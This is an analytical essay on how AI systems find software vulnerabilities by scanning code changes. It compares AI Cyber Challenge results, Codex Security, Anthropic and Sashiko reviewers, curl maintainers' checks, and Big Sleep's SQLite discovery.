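Delta tasks should suit directed fuzzing, since the diff supplies the target. Atlantis and BugBuster both used directed fuzzing, and they proved more flaws than any other system. But each system combined many techniques, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to credit a find to any one technique.

Directed fuzzing may not have been able to help much on these tasks. Ordinary fuzzing could already find roughly 13 of the 30 delta flaws within six hours, so aiming at the changed code could only have found those sooner. Most of the others needed an input in a very specific form, and knowing which function to reach doesn't help a fuzzer encode a URL or satisfy a regular expression.

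Directed fuzzing may still have found some flaws earlier, which would have earned extra points. It might also do better on flaws deep inside a program that ordinary fuzzers rarely reach.

### Delta scans against full scans

The fuzzer missed 29 flaws, and the systems found 22 of them, 15 in delta tasks and seven in full scans. That leaves seven that nobody found. Two are the curl flaws, in delta tasks. The other five are in Java and appear to belong to the full scan of PDFBox, a library for PDF files. If so, the results by mode are:

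| | Delta scans | Full scans |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 30 | 33 |
| Found by ordinary fuzzing | 13 (43%) | 21 (64%) |
| Missed by ordinary fuzzing | 17 | 12 |
| Of those missed, found by a competing system | 15 (88%) | 7 (58%) |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 |
| All flaws found by the competing systems | 26 to 28 (87–93%) | 26 to 28 (79–85%) |

The last row has ranges because the systems also missed two flaws that the fuzzer could find, and these may have been in either mode.

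There is some doubt about the fifth Java flaw, since Zhang and colleagues elsewhere mention only four PDFBox flaws that went unpatched because no system triggered them. If the fifth was in a delta task, the systems found 15 of 18 fuzzing-resistant flaws in delta scans (83%) and seven of 11 in full scans (64%), a smaller gap in the same direction.

Delta tasks contained 17 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed, so if the systems had been equally good in both modes, about 13 of the 22 extra finds would have come from delta tasks. The actual number was 15. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the systems are strong when a diff hints at the location, but the excess is only about two flaws.

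The difference in success rates, 88% for delta scans against 58% for full scans, could also be due to chance. With so few flaws, a gap at least this large in favour of delta scans would occur about 8% of the time even if both kinds of scan were equally effective. That calculation treats the flaws as independent, but the five missed in full scans were not.

All five seem to have been reachable through the same PDFBox harness, which led to six planted flaws. Four of these made the program hang, and two made it run out of memory. Hangs are hard to tell apart because they don't leave clear traces as crashes do. One flaw was so easy to trigger that the program kept hanging there, so the systems couldn't explore the code behind at least two of the others. A system could have patched that flaw and continued searching the repaired program, but none of them tried.

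If you leave out this one harness, the systems found every fuzzing-resistant flaw in the full scans, and the delta scans no longer have an advantage. A diff might have helped with the PDFBox flaws, but perhaps mainly by separating them from each other. The 24 delta tasks with planted flaws averaged 1.25 flaws each, while the nine full scans with planted flaws averaged 3.7. Flaws are much less likely to interfere with each other if each one arrives in its own diff.

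Other differences between the modes also make them harder to compare. Full scans had twice as much time. They also had different flaws, which may have been easier to find, since ordinary fuzzing found 64% of them but only 43% of the flaws in delta scans. If so, the comparison would understate the benefit of a diff.

Combining the results of seven systems probably hides more of the diff's effect. A flaw counts as found if any system found it, even if the other six missed it. The combined success rate was at least 79% in both modes, which left little room for improvement. Atlantis, the best single system, proved 43 flaws, a count that may include zero-days, so it found at most 68% of the planted ones. A diff could therefore have helped individual systems considerably without changing the combined result much.

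Diffs were not essential in these tasks, since systems that could search anywhere still found most of the planted flaws, including at least seven that a fuzzer with the right harness had missed. However, the harnesses already showed these systems where inputs entered the program, and the systems could safely assume that many of the projects contained planted flaws.

lkmidas reports that the tasks in the 2024 semifinal covered five whole codebases with 59 planted flaws, of which the teams found 22, or 37%. The overall rate rose to 86% in the final, which introduced delta tasks. Most of that rise must have causes other than the diffs, because the rate for full scans in the final was also at least 79%. By then, budgets were hundreds of times larger, the Linux kernel was no longer among the targets, and both the models and the teams' software had improved.

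### Eighteen, 25 or 27 zero-days

Because the tasks used real software, the systems could also find flaws that the organisers had not planted. Every team found at least one, but the published totals differ:

| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 18 | Real vulnerabilities as of August 2025, six in C projects and 12 in Java |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25 | Distinct zero-days across ten projects |
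| Woeste | 27 | Candidate issues that engineers later reproduced |

The last figure comes from Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, which describes how the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund helped check the findings and report them to maintainers. DARPA published its number when it announced the winners, before this checking was complete, so later work may have added to the count. The totals also depend on whether two crashes with related causes count as one flaw, and on whether bugs that aren't security problems are included.

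Woeste notes that some of the 27 were not serious enough to count as security issues, or fell outside what the project regards as a threat. The maintainers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, tell users to expect any type of exception when it processes a document, so they don't treat an exception as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27, but the project had not fixed it. If the maintainers had seen that report, the flaw was not a zero-day in the sense used here. DARPA's 18 also include one that maintainers independently found and patched at about the same time.

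The projects that Woeste lists partly show which mode produced the zero-days. Shadowsocks-libev, the monitoring tool HertzBeat and a program for converting healthcare data appeared only in full scans, so full scans produced confirmed findings in at least three projects. Curl appeared only in delta tasks, so delta tasks produced them in at least one. Mongoose and the colour-management library Little CMS appeared in both, so their zero-days could have come from either mode.

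Even the curl finding may not have been in new code. A fuzzer working on a delta task runs the whole program, so it can find an old flaw unrelated to the diff. Such a flaw could not have earned points in that task, but it would still be worth reporting.

The teams have since run their systems on other software. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, including PHP and the caching program memcached. Nobody planted these flaws, so they are better evidence of practical value than the competition scores. But the totals don't show how much of the searching began with a recent change.

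## What have security tools that scan every commit found in use?

In the AI Cyber Challenge, three-quarters of the diffs contained a planted flaw, but a commercial tool has to scan whatever programmers submit, and most of that contains no vulnerability. OpenAI's agent Aardvark is one of the better-documented commercial tools. The Hacker News says OpenAI unveiled it in October 2025. OpenAI renamed it Codex Security in March 2026.

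### From threat model to patch

Codex Security starts by building a threat model of the whole repository. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, it prompts a language model to summarise the program's structure and the points where outside input enters, classifies the type of project, runs specialised extraction tools and merges the results. Users can edit the threat model, which changes what later scans look for. For the program that contains `read_name`, the threat model should record that messages arrive from strangers on a network, so the program can't trust the lengths stated in them.

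The agent then checks each commit against the repository and the threat model. It reads code, writes and runs tests, and uses other tools, but it doesn't fuzz. In the `read_name` diff, it would have to look for another length check in the function that unpacks messages. According to the FAQ, the agent reviews merged commits, so the flaw may already be in the main version when the warning arrives.

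When the agent suspects a flaw, it tries to reproduce the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated container with a temporary copy of the project. For `read_name`, it might send the program a message with a 200-byte name. If the attempt works, Codex Security marks the finding as validated and attaches the commands and their output. If it fails, the finding stays unvalidated, with a log of what the agent tried.

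A test can check for more than a crash. For example, if a commit deleted a permission check, the agent could log in as an ordinary user and request an administrator-only page. But a test that calls `read_name` directly can give misleading results in the same way as a harness.

Finally, Codex Security proposes a patch, which here would probably restore the two deleted lines. A person reviews the patch and decides whether to turn it into a pull request.

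### 1.2 million commits in 30 days

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that Codex Security had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in its beta customers' repositories over the previous 30 days. It had produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. If each came from a separate commit, the rates work out as follows:

| Severity | Findings | Share of commits | In a project with 219 commits a day (Linux) | In a project with 11 commits a day (curl) |
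|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 792 | 0.07% | One a week | One every four or five months |
| High | 10,561 | 0.88% | Two a day | One every ten days |

Most projects could keep up with that many reports. It's hard to tell how many of them were right, because OpenAI doesn't say how many of the findings passed validation, or how many the customers confirmed or fixed.

Curl's record suggests some caution about the severity labels. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, writes in *ignore the slop* that the project last published a high-severity vulnerability in October 2023. At the average rate in the table, Codex Security would have produced almost 90 high-severity findings in curl over the next two and a half years. The real number would surely be lower, because curl has been tested unusually thoroughly. But the gap is large enough that OpenAI and a strict maintainer probably mean different things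 by "high".

OpenAI also said that the tool's false-positive rate fell by more than half during the beta, and that findings with exaggerated severity became over 90% less common. Because these figures are relative, a fall by half could mean from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%, which would make a big difference to whoever reads the reports.

The number of flaws the tool missed is also unknown. OpenAI estimated in its original announcement that around 1.2% of commits introduce bugs, which would come to about 14,400 of the 1.2 million. Dividing the 11,353 findings by 14,400 wouldn't give the share of vulnerabilities the tool caught, because the estimate covers bugs of all kinds, most of which aren't vulnerabilities, and an unknown share of the findings are false alarms.

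A comparison with the kernel data doesn't settle the matter either. About one kernel commit in 218 introduced a known vulnerability. At that rate, the 1.2 million commits would include about 5,500 vulnerable ones, fewer than half the number of findings. Plausible explanations are that customers' commits are riskier than the kernel's, that many kernel vulnerabilities haven't been traced to a commit, and that many of the findings are wrong or overrated.

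### What the 92% measures

OpenAI published one recall figure for Aardvark, which identified 92% of the known and artificially introduced vulnerabilities in tests on what OpenAI calls "golden" repositories. This is weak evidence of the "real-world effectiveness" OpenAI claims, because OpenAI doesn't say how many vulnerabilities there were, how many false alarms Aardvark raised, or whether Aardvark received the commits that introduced the vulnerabilities. GPT-5, the model behind Aardvark, may also have seen some of the known vulnerabilities and their fixes in training.

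High recall on planted flaws isn't unusual. The AI Cyber Challenge systems together found 86% of the flaws planted for them, and they had to prove each one by triggering a crash.

One way to estimate a tool's recall in the field is to wait until people find vulnerabilities by other means in commits it has already scanned, then count how many of those commits it flagged. This would be slow, because vulnerabilities in large C and C++ projects last about four years on average. A quicker way is to run the tool on old commits with known flaws. Outsiders can't freely do that with Codex Security, because OpenAI open-sourced its command-line program in July 2026 but kept access to the scanner itself restricted (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*).

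### Old flaws in a commit scan

A tool that scans every commit may also scan older code. When a user connects a repository, Codex Security first works backwards through its history from the newest commit. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security setup*, users choose a "history window" that sets how far back the scan goes. This first scan takes hours, or days for a large repository, and then the tool checks new commits as they arrive.

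So the 1.2 million commits may include many old ones. The histories of FFmpeg and the Linux kernel together contain over a million commits, so one customer who connected both, with a window long enough to cover them, would account for nearly the whole total. OpenAI doesn't separate new commits from old.

Every line of a program arrived in some commit, so scanning the complete history would eventually cover them all, but wastefully. Stenberg calculates that programmers have written each line of curl's production code 4.14 times on average. Scanning every curl commit would therefore mean reading roughly four times as much code as scanning the current version, and about three-quarters of that code would no longer exist. However, each change would come with its commit message and the lines it replaced. OpenAI's *Codex Security*, a more recent help page, lists a full-repository scan and a commit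 scan as separate choices.

The best outside check on the tool is the CVE numbers assigned to flaws it found, since someone other than OpenAI has usually had to accept that each flaw is real. It had ten by October 2025 and 14 by March 2026, plus apparently two more for flaws that other people had also reported. At least ten of these flaws must have been found before the month that produced the 11,353 findings, although The Hacker News presents them as part of that total.

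OpenAI lists 16 vulnerabilities as examples, seven of them in the file-analysis platform Thorium. About half of the 16 are memory errors or crashes of the kind that fuzzers are built to find. The rest include a way to bypass two-factor authentication in the code-hosting program GOGS, and a Thorium component that didn't verify encrypted connections. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss both, so the agent finds some kinds of bugs that fuzzing in continuous integration misses.

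The list doesn't show whether the flaws were new when the agent found them. OpenAI gives a CVE number and a short description for each flaw but not the commit that introduced it, and the year in a CVE number doesn't show when the flaw entered the code. CVE-2025-32990, an overflow in the encryption library GnuTLS, could have been introduced in 2025 or many years earlier.

Codex Security found a bug in curl that dates from mid-2025, when a programmer gave two options the same numeric value. As a result, applications could no longer clear curl's saved DNS results without also clearing its saved connections. Three people reviewed the change and two approved it. The bug was in every release from 8.16.0 to 8.19.0, so the tool found it several months too late to keep it out of a release.

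### Comments before the merge

Other tools comment on a pull request before anyone merges it. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes an early version of one such tool, which looks only for security flaws and filters out likely false alarms. Anthropic reports that the tool found two vulnerabilities in the company's own code. The first was in an internal program that ran a small web server on the employee's computer. An outside attacker could have used DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a hostile website as a local address, to reach that server and run code on the machine. The second would have let an attacker misuse a credential management system to send requests of the attacker's choosing. Anthropic says it fixed both, but doesn't say how many pull requests the tool had checked or how many alarms it had raised.

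Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a more expensive reviewer that looks for bugs of all kinds. Several agents search the change in parallel, then check each other's candidate bugs and rank the remaining ones. A review takes about 20 minutes. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

| Size of pull request | Share with findings | Average number of issues |
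|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |

Large changes produced more findings than small ones, but fewer per line. Small changes averaged more than ten issues per thousand lines, and large ones averaged fewer than 7.5. Small changes may contain more mistakes per line, or the agents may have read them more thoroughly.

Very few of these issues can be vulnerabilities, because ten per thousand lines is about 300 times the highest density of reported vulnerabilities that Ozment and Schechter found in new OpenBSD code. That rate is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate that 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. A pull request can contain several commits, but that can hardly explain why nearly a third of the smallest pull requests had issues, so the two companies must be counting different things.

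Anthropic says that its engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, but the figure leaves out any incorrect findings that engineers ignored without marking. Facebook used a stricter measure for its Infer analyser, the share of reports that developers fixed, which was over 70% during code review. Anthropic doesn't give a comparable figure.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that an automated review of every change would have stopped roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had all passed the checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to spot than average. The company doesn't say how many false alarms the review would have raised. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. A reviewing model from the same family may share some of Claude's blind spots, which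 a test on older, mostly human mistakes would not reveal.

### What a review costs

Anthropic says a review costs $15 to $25 on average. At $20 each, reviewing the kernel's 219 commits a day would cost about $4,400 a day. The kernel gets about one vulnerable commit a day, so finding each one would cost about $4,400, or more if the reviewer missed some.

Searching old code can cost less than that. In November 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reported on an OpenAI scan of the existing kernel source, which has more than 40 million lines. Agents picked out the security-relevant parts themselves and found 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user gain extra privileges. Maintainers had already patched 61 of them. Computing cost about $1.21 million, or some $1,300 per flaw.

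This comparison is rough, and it somewhat understates the value of the pull-request reviewer, which also catches ordinary bugs worth fixing. The full scan also had decades of accumulated flaws to find, and a second scan would presumably find fewer for the same money. But the comparison shows that scanning recent commits isn't necessarily the cheaper way to find vulnerabilities, at least in a codebase nobody has searched with a comparable model before.

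Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) describes GitHub's checks on local changes and pull requests, and a separate AI scan of the main branch. The main-branch scan has to choose which files and functions to examine within a time limit, whereas the diff largely determines what a pull-request check examines. GitHub says it detected more than 200 million vulnerabilities from January to October 2026. People reported a little over 40,000 CVEs worldwide in all of 2024. GitHub hosts a huge amount of private code whose vulnerabilities would never receive CVE numbers, but a "detection" here is still clearly a much weaker claim than a confirmed vulnerability.

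### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers send proposed changes (patches) to public mailing lists, so outsiders can examine an AI reviewer's work there more easily than inside a company. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced a system that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel list and several others. Sashiko was running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at the time. It reviews each patch from different angles in several stages, using prompts written for particular parts of the kernel.

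Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs whose fixes carried a "Fixes:" tag, and it found 53% of them. A couple of months earlier, it had found a little over 30%. He credits the improvement to better models, prompts and review stages. He did not filter the bugs, so they include build failures and performance problems that are almost impossible to see by reading code. Some misses may also come from the errors that Lyu and colleagues found in such tags.

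This result shows that Sashiko finds many bugs that human review lets through, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to add it. Sashiko's README also claims that the system is "in some sense" already above human level, because human reviewers missed all of these bugs, but the test can't show that. If a reviewer catches a bug before the patch goes in, it never gets a "Fixes:" tag, so human reviewers would score zero on this test no matter how good they were.

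The test didn't measure false alarms, because every commit in it had a bug. Gushchin writes that Sashiko is "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicks, and he asks for a vetted set of harmless commits to test it on. The studies of language models described earlier also lacked such a set.

bexelbie (2026), in *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, looked at what the reviews were about. Sashiko had reported something on 252 of 406 sets of patches for the kernel's memory-management code. The full text was available for 204 of those reviews, and a script sorted their 466 findings by typical phrases such as "this patch adds" or "pre-existing":

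| Subject of the finding | Share of findings | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| The patch itself | 72% | 74 |
| How the patch interacts with existing code | 12% | 103 |
| A bug that was already there | 9% | 62 |
| Unclassified | 8% | 47 |

The interaction findings are the ones that require a reviewer to read beyond the diff. Old bugs appeared in only 19% of the reviews, but in those reviews they took up more than a quarter of the text on average. A developer who submits a small patch may therefore receive a report on somebody else's bug, much like the Facebook developers who ignored Infer's nightly reports. bexelbie had suspected that Sashiko kept reporting the same old bugs, but found almost no repetition. The script could not check whether any of the findings were correct.

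Maintainers disagree about that. Replying to the announcement, Lorenzo Stoakes, who works on memory management, wrote that the false-positive rate had to come down a fair bit before Sashiko should email its reviews. In the same exchange, Gushchin quotes him as saying he was going to fix bugs that Sashiko had reported in his own patches. Two months later, Kozlowski (2026) complained in *Stop false review statements* of many false positives, misleading comments and "useless noise".

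Tso (2026) replied in the same thread that developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, had reached the opposite conclusion. They ran a trial in which only the patch's author and the maintainer received the reviews, and found the false alarm rate low enough that they decided to ask for reviews on their public list. Gushchin acknowledged in March that Sashiko has good prompts for some parts of the kernel and few for others, which may explain the disagreement. Maintainers may also differ in how many wrong comments they will tolerate for each useful one.

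### What curl's maintainers confirmed

curl's maintainers have published some of the most careful outside assessments of AI findings. Stenberg writes that three AI scanners, including Codex Security, led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings became CVEs, so around one fix in 20 was for a vulnerability.

The maintainers have also checked two reports from Anthropic's models. Both came from full scans rather than scans of individual commits, but they show how much a tool's findings can differ from the maintainers' conclusions. The first, from Mythos in May 2026, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers judged one to be a low-severity vulnerability, one an ordinary bug, and three false alarms.

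The second came from a service called OSS Scanner. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November 2026. The maintainers confirmed five, all low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Part of the gap is because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

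If OpenAI's 11,353 findings shrank in the same proportion, about 1,260 vulnerabilities would remain, but there is no particular reason to expect the same proportion from a different tool on different code. OpenAI's count also includes only findings rated high severity or above, whereas Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low. The share of OpenAI's findings that are real vulnerabilities could be anywhere from a small fraction to nearly all, and only the customers can tell.

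The curl project uses GitHub's Copilot and Augment to review pull requests. Stenberg writes that curl's merges "would be worse without them", although bugs still get through. He considers human reviewers much better overall, partly because they keep a change in line with the project's design. On complicated changes, though, the bots often find another issue or two after the human reviewers have no more comments, and most of these are worth fixing before the merge.

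## What happens when a commit is only the starting point of the search?

The AI reviewers that curl and the Linux kernel use look for problems in a commit, but an agent can also start from a commit and end up examining other parts of the program. The best-known example is Big Sleep, which Project Zero built with Google DeepMind and which found the SQLite flaw mentioned earlier in October 2024. Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. ITPro notes that Google acknowledged other AI tools had already found different kinds of flaws.

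The commit that led Big Sleep to the flaw was older than the flaw, so this was not a delta scan. It is easy to mistake for one because the operators gave Big Sleep recent commits to read.

### A lost check in SQLite

SQLite's `generate_series` function returns a series of numbers as a table. When a query uses this table, SQLite gives the function's planning code a list of the query's conditions, each with the number of the column it applies to. Column 0 holds the value, and columns 1, 2 and 3 hold the start, stop and step of the series. The special column number −1 stands for the row number.

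On 22 August 2024, a developer improved how the function handles conditions on the value column, as SQLite's *Check-in d50b784807* (2024) shows. With simplified code and new variable names, the important part of the diff looks like this:

```
-    if (column < 1) continue;
+    if (column == 0) {
+        /* new code for conditions on the value */
+        continue;
+    }
     i = column - 1;
     assert(i >= 0 && i <= 2);
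     ...
     index[i] = n;
```

The old check skipped columns 0 and −1. The new one skips only column 0, so a condition on the row number, which is column −1, reaches the code below. That code turns −1 into −2 and writes two places before the start of the array, causing a stack buffer underflow (the stack is the memory that holds a function's local variables). In Project Zero's tests, the write damaged a pointer that the program was about to use, which an attacker could probably exploit.

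The `assert` line stops the program if `i` is not 0, 1 or 2. It was there before the change, but it only works in debugging builds, so it wouldn't have protected users of a normal release.

SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on 9 October, 48 days after it was introduced, by putting the old check back around the new code. The message in SQLite's *Check-in 41d58a01* (2024) identifies the August commit as the cause, so dating the flaw doesn't require tracing lines.

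### How the agent got there

Project Zero collected recent SQLite commits and removed trivial ones by hand. It gave the agent a commit's message and diff, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain in the current code. In the successful run, the starting commit was from 4 June, 79 days before the flaw existed. That commit corrected how SQLite plans certain queries on virtual tables, which are tables that code produces on demand, like `generate_series` (SQLite, 2024).

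The commit and the flaw were also less similar than SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* implies. The June commit seems to have fixed an ordinary planning bug rather than a vulnerability, and Project Zero calls the new flaw only "loosely related" to it.

The run, which used Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro, went roughly like this:

1. The agent read the June diff and suspected that two functions in SQLite's query planner mishandled the conditions in a query.
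2. It adapted a test from the commit and ran it. The test didn't work, because it needed an optional module that this build lacked.
3. The agent looked for other virtual tables, found several, and chose `generate_series`.
4. It wrote queries to trigger the suspected mistake, although it was still vague about what the mistake was. The program crashed in the planning code for `generate_series`, which was not one of the two functions it had suspected.
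5. After the crash, the agent traced the problem to column −1 and wrote a short query that triggered it by asking for row number 1.

The agent gave a clear explanation only after the crash, so being able to run the program was essential. If it could only have written review comments, it would have reported a vague suspicion about the wrong functions, which the developers would probably have counted as a false alarm.

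The failed test in step 2 may have been lucky. If the missing module had been available, the agent might have kept testing that module's table and never tried `generate_series`. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because Project Zero reports that the model often went straight to `generate_series` when it wrote tests. It seems to have learned SQLite well in training.

### What people supplied

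Project Zero's researchers chose SQLite, partly because a team in the AI Cyber Challenge had found a less serious flaw in it. They also selected the commits, wrote the prompt, and gave the agent a debugger and a tool for browsing the code.

They also built SQLite with assertions turned on, which probably helped a lot. When the agent's query broke the assumption about `i`, the program stopped at that line and printed the assumption. In a normal build, the same query would have corrupted memory, which doesn't always cause a crash, and any crash could have happened later. The researchers themselves worked out what the flaw would do in a normal build.

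The agent decided what to read, changed its target when the test failed, wrote the queries and found the cause of the crash. Project Zero considered the agent's final summary almost ready to send to the developers.

Project Zero published one successful run but no success rate, so readers can't tell whether the flaw turns up in every second run or once in a thousand. Finding it would take far more runs in the second case.

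### Why fuzzers had missed it

OSS-Fuzz typically detects a regression within about five days, but it could not find this one because it built SQLite without `generate_series`. Another harness contained an older version of the planning code that didn't have the flaw. A third setup covered the right program, but few people seem to have used it.

Project Zero then tested whether a fuzzer with a suitable setup could find the flaw. The researchers ran the fuzzer AFL on the command-line program that the agent had used, with sample inputs that contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL didn't find the flaw in 150 processor-hours. The researchers also tried adding the keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary. They concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if a sample input was already very close to the query that caused the crash.

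The diff suggests why. A condition on the row number runs the same lines of the planning function as a condition on the start column. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code, so it has little basis for favoring a query on the row number over any other.

This was not a very demanding test of the agent. AFL makes mostly random changes, which usually make a valid database query invalid, and SQLite rejects invalid queries immediately. Project Zero thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. It also didn't report the agent's computing time, so we can't tell whether the agent used less than AFL's 150 hours.

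Gaps in the harnesses are a better explanation than saturation for why the regular fuzzers missed a SQLite bug from August 2024. Project Zero suggests that AFL, which found many SQLite bugs in 2015, has reached a "natural saturation point" there. That could explain why AFL finds few old bugs, but this bug was new.

### Did the commit locate the flaw?

The June commit narrowed the search but didn't locate the flaw. It led the agent to the part of SQLite that plans queries on virtual tables. The agent was already close, because one of the functions it suspected does lead to the flawed planning code when the query is on `generate_series`. But the agent chose that table on its own, and the June commit came before the check was deleted.

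A delta scan of the August commit would have been more direct. The commit's diff contains the deleted check and, about 40 lines below, the assertion that relied on it. Project Zero's collection went back at least to June, so it may have included the August commit. If so, it would be interesting to know whether the agent also found the flaw from that commit.

To measure how much the June commit helped, Project Zero could have repeated the search with other starting points. The results might be read as follows:

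| Starting point | What it would mean if the agent found the flaw as often as with the June commit |
|---|---|
| SQLite's code alone | The commit made little difference |
| A commit to an unrelated part of SQLite | The agent needed something to start from, but almost anything would do |
| A sentence telling it to examine queries on virtual tables | The topic of the commit helped, but its details didn't |

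The first result is quite possible, given how readily the model turned to `generate_series`. But Project Zero chose to start from commits because it thought the models of the time were worse at open-ended searches.

We would learn almost nothing about whether the commit helped from one failed run without it. Suppose the agent finds the flaw in 1% of runs, with or without the commit. There would be a 37% chance that 100 runs without it all failed, and it would take about 300 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

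Commits could also help even if none of them were related to a flaw. An agent given the same prompt a hundred times may keep returning to the same few files, whereas a hundred different commits would start it in many different places. Randomly chosen functions might do this just as well, and comparing the two would show whether the project's history contributes anything beyond variety.

### When the agent chooses the commit

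In the GhostScript search described earlier, the agent, rather than a person, chose the commit. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual machine with the latest version of the project and ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions on how to use them. The model therefore seems to have read the Git history without being told to, although people had chosen the project and asked for memory errors.

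The commit was also a much more specific lead than the one in the SQLite case, because it pointed to a function whose other callers Claude could check. Claude found a caller with the same problem and created a file that crashed GhostScript. SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) calls the flaw a stack buffer underflow, the same type as in SQLite.

In this run, Claude turned to the commit history only after its other methods had failed, which provides a rough version of the comparison missing for Big Sleep and suggests the commit helped. However, Claude may have learned useful things about the program during the failed attempts, and Anthropic chose this run as an example because it succeeded.

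Claude didn't need a commit to find the other two flaws that Anthropic describes. In OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, it searched for calls to functions that programmers often use unsafely. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, it recognised that compressed data can be larger than the original, a case the code didn't handle. Anthropic says it validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, but doesn't say how many of them Claude found through commit history.

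Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, identified apparent fixes for all three flaws in the projects' public repositories. About two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, he could find no CVE number for any of the flaws, and the GhostScript fix was not yet in a release. He wondered whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about the flaws' importance. Two weeks is a short time for assigning CVE numbers, so their absence is weak evidence of disagreement, and the fixes suggest that the maintainers thought there was something to repair.

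In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team describes agents that search the browser's code using a knowledge base that contains Chrome's entire Git history and every earlier CVE. The agents use the history as background for a full scan, so they don't have to start from a particular commit. An early version of the system found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years, but Google added the knowledge base after that, so the history didn't contribute to this find.

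Attackers can also automate how they read fixes. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that Google found an attacker's system that compared code from before and after security patches to look for weaknesses.

### What Big Sleep has found since

Big Sleep's next widely reported discovery also started from information that people supplied. Google's *A summer of security* says that the agent found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, "based on intel" from Google's threat intelligence group. Attackers already knew about it, and Google thought they might soon use it. According to SecurityWeek, a query could contain more aggregate terms (such as sums and averages) than there were available columns, which corrupted memory. SQLite's developers released a fix in late June 2025.

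SecurityWeek had no further details, so it's unclear how much the intelligence narrowed the search. It might have been little more than the name of the program, or it might have nearly described the flaw, in which case the agent would have come closer to reproducing a known flaw than to discovering a new one.

In August 2025, Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities it had reported from Big Sleep's work. Dataconomy (2025) says they were mainly in programs such as FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. FFmpeg's security page now marks bugs found by Big Sleep with the tag BIGSLEEP, according to The Hacker News (2026). The tag lets outsiders confirm that the project recognised these bugs, but it doesn't show whether a commit led the agent to them.

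By July 2026, Big Sleep was also scanning new commits. Google runs it on all changes to Chrome every 24 hours, together with CodeMender, an agent that repairs vulnerabilities. Google checks changes as they arrive because it considers scans of the whole codebase too slow to keep up with Chrome's development. In May, the two tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching production, including a critical one.

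Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. That is an average of 536 per version, compared with about 20 new bugs stopped in a month. The two figures cover different periods, and Google doesn't say how many of the fixed bugs were old or how many were found by AI systems. Still, the difference is roughly what you would expect if most of Chrome's vulnerabilities were already in the code when the daily scans began.

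## Which vulnerabilities does a scan of recent commits miss?

Most flaws that a commit scan misses are older than the commits it reads. In 1998, OpenBSD's developers added a feature that lets a computer report which parts of a transmission have arrived, so that the sender resends only the missing parts. Their code checked the end of the reported range but not the start. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model used this mistake and a second one to crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the internet's main transmission protocol. A scan of the past 20 years of OpenBSD commits would have missed the 1998 mistake.

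Going further back in the history would solve that problem, but it wouldn't solve some of the others.

### Harmless commits that combine

Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that became public in April 2026, lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, traces it to changes in three different years:

- In 2011, developers added an encryption routine for secure networking that used its caller's output buffer as scratch space. Only the kernel's own networking code called it, so this did no harm.
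- In 2015, they let ordinary programs pass data from files to the kernel's encryption routines, using the copies of files that Linux keeps in memory. The same year, they moved the 2011 routine to a new interface, and it began writing four bytes past the end of its output. Input and output were still in separate memory, so the files were safe.
- In 2017, an optimisation made decryption use the same memory for both. The stray four bytes could now land in the in-memory copy of a file that the user had permission to read but not to change.

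Im considers each change reasonable on its own. The 2017 commit is named as the cause in both the kernel's fix and a developer's message archived by Openwall (2026), so a delta scan of that commit could in principle have caught the flaw. But the scanner would have had to check what every encryption routine did with its output buffer, and the one that misused its buffer was in another file.

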